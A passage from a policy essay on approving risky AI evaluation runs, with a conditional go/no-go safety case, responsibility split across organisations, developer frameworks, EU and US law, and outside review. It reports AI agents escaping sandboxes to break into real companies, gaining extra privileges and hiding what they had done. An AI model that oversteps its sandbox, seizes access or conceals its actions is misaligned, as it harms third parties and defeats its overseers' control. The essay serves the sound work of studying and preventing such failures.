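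The evaluator can't measure such a small b directly. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 800 configurations are faulty would take about 2,400 separately built environments without a single fault. Testing the same environment 2,400 times would not count, because every test would share its faults. The decision therefore has to rest on checks of the environment that the agents will actually use, written as conditions:

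> **Go with conditions.** The evaluator authorises up to 300 runs of the named cyber evaluation on the named checkpoint, with safeguards off, at most 100 million tokens per run and access only to the software mirror. The estimated chance of an incident is 0.17%, against a limit of 0.2%. This estimate assumes that b is 0.001 and m is 0.1.
>
> 1. Before the first run, someone who did not build the sandbox attacks the boundary and tests every connection. They repeat this after any change to the environment.
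> 2. Each run uses its own read-only copy of the mirror.
> 3. A known solution works from the agent's starting point within every stated restriction.
> 4. The monitor and its records do not depend on the sandbox's network settings. In a drill, staff open the boundary on an isolated test network and confirm that the monitor still stops a planted action.
> 5. The first 30 runs use at most 10 million tokens each. The rest start only after a review finds no open connection and no out-of-scope action.
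> 6. Staff stop all runs if an agent reaches anything beyond the mirror or if monitoring fails.
>
> If any condition fails, the decision becomes no-go. It expires after 30 days, or as soon as the model, tools, tasks or budget change.
>
> Name, signature and date:

An evaluator that limits the probability of any incident to 1 in 10,000 would have to refuse even the revised plan. It could instead move the evaluation to a fully closed range, where the agents have no mirror to exploit, and write a new safety case for that environment.

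## Who decides whether a run may go ahead

The go-ahead in the worked example needs one signature, but many evaluation runs involve several organisations, each controlling only part of what keeps the run safe.

| Party | What it decides | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which model to supply, which safeguards to switch off and when to withdraw access | The settings of a sandbox that somebody else built |
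| Contracted evaluator | The tasks, the environment and its connections | The model's training and abilities |
| Independent or government evaluator | Whether to run its own tests, and how | The model's training and abilities |
| Infrastructure host | Who may use its machines and when to suspend an account | What its customers say they are doing |
| Outsiders | Nothing before the run | All of it |

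The developer has the most power over whether a run goes ahead, because nobody else can run an unreleased model without its help. AISI designed its July exercise but depended on developers to switch off their cyber classifiers, and the developers could have asked about the open internet connection before doing so. A host can suspend a customer but may not know that an evaluation is running. GitHub helped clean up after AISI's agents but had no say in whether they ran.

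An evaluator can't ask the outsiders an agent might attack for permission, because it doesn't know who they are. Someone else has to represent their interests, and the team that wants the test result is a poor choice.

### How a check falls between two organisations

When two organisations share an evaluation, each may leave a check to the other. Anthropic traced its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. Meta said Irregular had wrongly given Meta's model access to the internet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Both developers could have tested the connection themselves, even if that account of the error is fair.

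Sharing responsibility with a second organisation can make a run less safe. Suppose a check catches 90% of open connections. If one organisation has sole responsibility and always checks, it misses 10%. If two organisations both check independently, they miss 1%. But if each skips half its checks because it trusts the other, each misses 55%, and together they miss about 30%.

Within a single company, a duty can also end up with no team responsible for it. OpenAI monitored its employees' coding agents but not the July evaluation. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated the model that escaped. OpenAI had therefore decided how closely to monitor the model based on a guess about the abilities the evaluation was meant to test.

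Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that employees decided how to test the model, whether to supervise it and how quickly to resume. State attorneys general obtained commitments about such decisions when OpenAI restructured, and the group argues that the nonprofit overseeing the company must ultimately answer for them. Formal responsibility at that level is useful only if it affects what the people on call do, since they advised letting the run continue in June.

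One remedy is to give each claim in the safety case a named owner and have the organisation that launches the agents sign off on the whole case. The developer should keep a veto over the run, because it knows the model best and can withdraw it. Each organisation should check the other's claims itself when a test takes only minutes.

### What the developers' frameworks require

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie risk judgements to a release, to internal use or to a capability that the developer has already identified. They do not generally require a judgement before each internal evaluation run.

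Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, relies on Risk Reports published every three to six months. These cover released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including, at a minimum, "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, during which an agent could finish many evaluation runs.

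Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. If the argument depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. These rules don't require any of them to approve individual runs. The policy treats evaluations as evidence about catastrophic risks, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and an agent breaking into one company's server is far less severe. Anthropic's newer rules for outside evaluators partly fill this gap by requiring a check of the isolation before every evaluation.

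Earlier versions of the policy were stricter about development. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development. This argument is serious when a pause would delay development by months, but it hardly justifies skipping a day of sandbox checks.

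OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to covering test runs. Its April 2025 version has a section on "increasing safeguards before internal use and further development". OpenAI says models with High capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models with Critical capability also need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

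OpenAI learns whether a model is Critical by evaluating it, so the extra duty may begin only after the run where it was most needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced the first model the company had designated Critical for cybersecurity. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July had no such designation, although they had found previously unknown flaws, which is one of the abilities OpenAI looks for at that level.

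OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, applies to models the company has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for safety case reviews before external launches of models that reach relevant capability thresholds. It extends these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. A sandbox test of a new model is neither a launch nor a large-scale deployment.

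OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then assessed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its strictest security for all cyber-related work. The company made these changes before updating its Preparedness Framework, which it said it would revise. The new requirements set conditions for starting a run, but meeting a security standard isn't the same as judging whether a particular test is worth its risk.

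In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. It said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of this kind, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The process that OpenAI is introducing internally has several checks, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report:

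- A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check the argument.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, staff pause every affected run.

An evaluation run could use the same process with few changes. The July attack came from an evaluation, so it would be odd to require a stronger argument for training a model than for giving a model a hacking task with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still treats research mainly as a matter of sandboxing models, and lists alignment tests and close monitoring under internal deployment.

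### European law

The EU's AI Act gives regulators their strongest powers over frontier developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

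By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that formal investigations could open that month. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this testing because it exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. This exemption fits the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, since OpenAI never intended to release it, but fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well because that model was already public.

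The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that agents attacking companies over the live internet were being tested in those conditions. The developers could reply that, under the Act, such testing means planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and that they had planned for the agents to stay inside a simulation.

The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. But a break-in at a few companies may not count as a systemic risk, and it is unclear how far the duty extends to a model that never reaches the market. Even if the Commission wins on every point, the Act would punish poor risk management but not require an evaluator to get permission for each run.

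### American law

The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It is hard to apply to these incidents because the agents that carried out the break-ins are not legal persons, and the evaluators can argue that they authorised attacks only on simulated targets. That argument is weaker for a company that restarts a run after seeing its agents break out, as OpenAI did on 7 July, but even that may be carelessness rather than the intent the Act requires.

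Victims can sue under the Act too, but it bars claims for negligent software design. Ordinary negligence law may suit them better, since those claims depend on whether the harm was foreseeable and the precautions were reasonable. After the disclosures of July 2026, an evaluator would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. In August, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI that the break-ins may have been illegal and ordered it to preserve its records, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

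According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report a critical safety incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI was therefore not legally required to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened it.

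In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could require a signed risk judgement before a dangerous run. If they don't, an auditor may only be able to confirm that a company followed whatever procedure it had.

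Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of them law. The discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would affect testing the most. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers a financial reason to protect third parties during a run, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which could be too late for anyone the model had attacked during testing.

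### Outside review and shared standards

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, shows how outsiders can assess models that the public can't use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of these agents escaped sandboxes, gained extra privileges or tried to hide what they had done.

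That was two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so developers already had evidence from across the industry that sandboxes and alignment training could fail. A review of this kind can reveal patterns that one company would dismiss as a fluke, but it can't approve an individual evaluation at short notice, and it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

After OpenAI's disclosure, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. It wants investigators to find out what caused an agent's behaviour and whether particular training runs reinforced it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether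 the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators first publish the basic facts from narrower inquiries. METR had much less access in its own investigation at OpenAI than it is calling for.

Developers are now inviting more outside evaluators to assess their models. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. For evaluation runs, access would be most useful before launch, because an assessor who sees the plan and the sandbox then can raise objections in time to affect the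 run.

Outside reviewers also depend on staff who are free to talk to them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI fired them abruptly and left colleagues afraid to disagree openly or work with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. The letter gives only their side of the dispute, but staff who can't tell which conversations with an assessor are allowed are likely to have fewer of them.

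Shared standards could help most with duties that each organisation may assume another is handling. Anthropic called for stronger standards on how evaluators build and secure test environments, and Irregular said it was developing a set. The Frontier Model Forum's good practices and the US agencies' incident guidance supply some of the content. A good standard would state who tests each connection and what record they hand over, so that assuming someone else had checked would plainly be a breach. Companies that sell or commission evaluations have an interest in standards they can meet cheaply, which is a reason for others to help write them.

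### The case for and against prior approval

Requiring an evaluator to get permission from someone outside its organisation before a dangerous run would protect outsiders before any harm occurs, whereas fines and investigations come afterwards. It would also force the evaluator to write down its reasons. Before OpenAI's restart on 7 July, for example, an outside reviewer would at least have had reason to ask what had changed since the last breakout.

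The obvious drawback of requiring outside approval is delay. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of its workloads were still on hold. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. AISI needed about two months to resume most of its evaluations. These burdens came from better safeguards, with no outside approver involved. An approver would probably demand similar safeguards and then take time to check them.

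Delaying a test endangers the public mainly when the model is used before it is tested. If the developer can't release the model until the test is done, the delay mostly hurts the developer, which gives it a reason to prepare a good safety case early. The same rule has to cover internal use, because otherwise a developer could use an untested model on its own systems while waiting for permission to test it.

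Approving every run separately would be impractical. At half an hour each, the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have taken about 70,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of one person's work. An approver would instead have to judge an environment and a class of tests, and review that judgment when something important changed. Evaluators can reuse a safety case for a closed range in a similar way.

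An approver may also be too cautious. People will blame it if a run it allowed harms someone, but they may never learn of a danger that went undetected because it refused a test. Evaluators would then propose easier tests that the approver is sure to allow, and developers would know less about their models. Requiring the approver to explain each refusal, including what the developer will do without the result, would make this loss visible.

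It is also unclear who is qualified to approve a run. AISI has more experience than most public bodies, and its run went badly wrong. A government institute that approved its own evaluations would have the same conflict of interest as a company that did so. ARC Evals' committee had expertise and some independence from the team, but it could not make decisions that bound the team. Biology has a stronger model, in which the institution reviews the work first and the most dangerous work then gets an independent review.

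Disclosure is the hardest problem. OpenAI revealed its agents' attack although the state laws didn't require it to, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts. Both then faced questions from legislators and regulators. A company that expects to lose permission to run tests if it reports honestly has a reason to search less carefully next time. US aviation has long dealt with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report accidental violations. For evaluations, leniency for prompt reports would work better if companies also had to search their transcripts and the reporting threshold were much lower than in the state laws. Victims should keep their right to compensation even when a company is treated leniently.

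These objections apply more to a general licence for testing than to required approval for a small class of runs. Outside approval is easiest to justify when the model may be stronger than any the evaluator has contained, its safeguards are off and the agent has a route to real systems. For runs in a closed range, a reviewer from outside the evaluation team could check the safety case, and auditors could sample the records later. For runs that need outside approval, the approver should have a deadline. If the approver misses it, the run, the model's release and any wider internal use should all wait until it answers.
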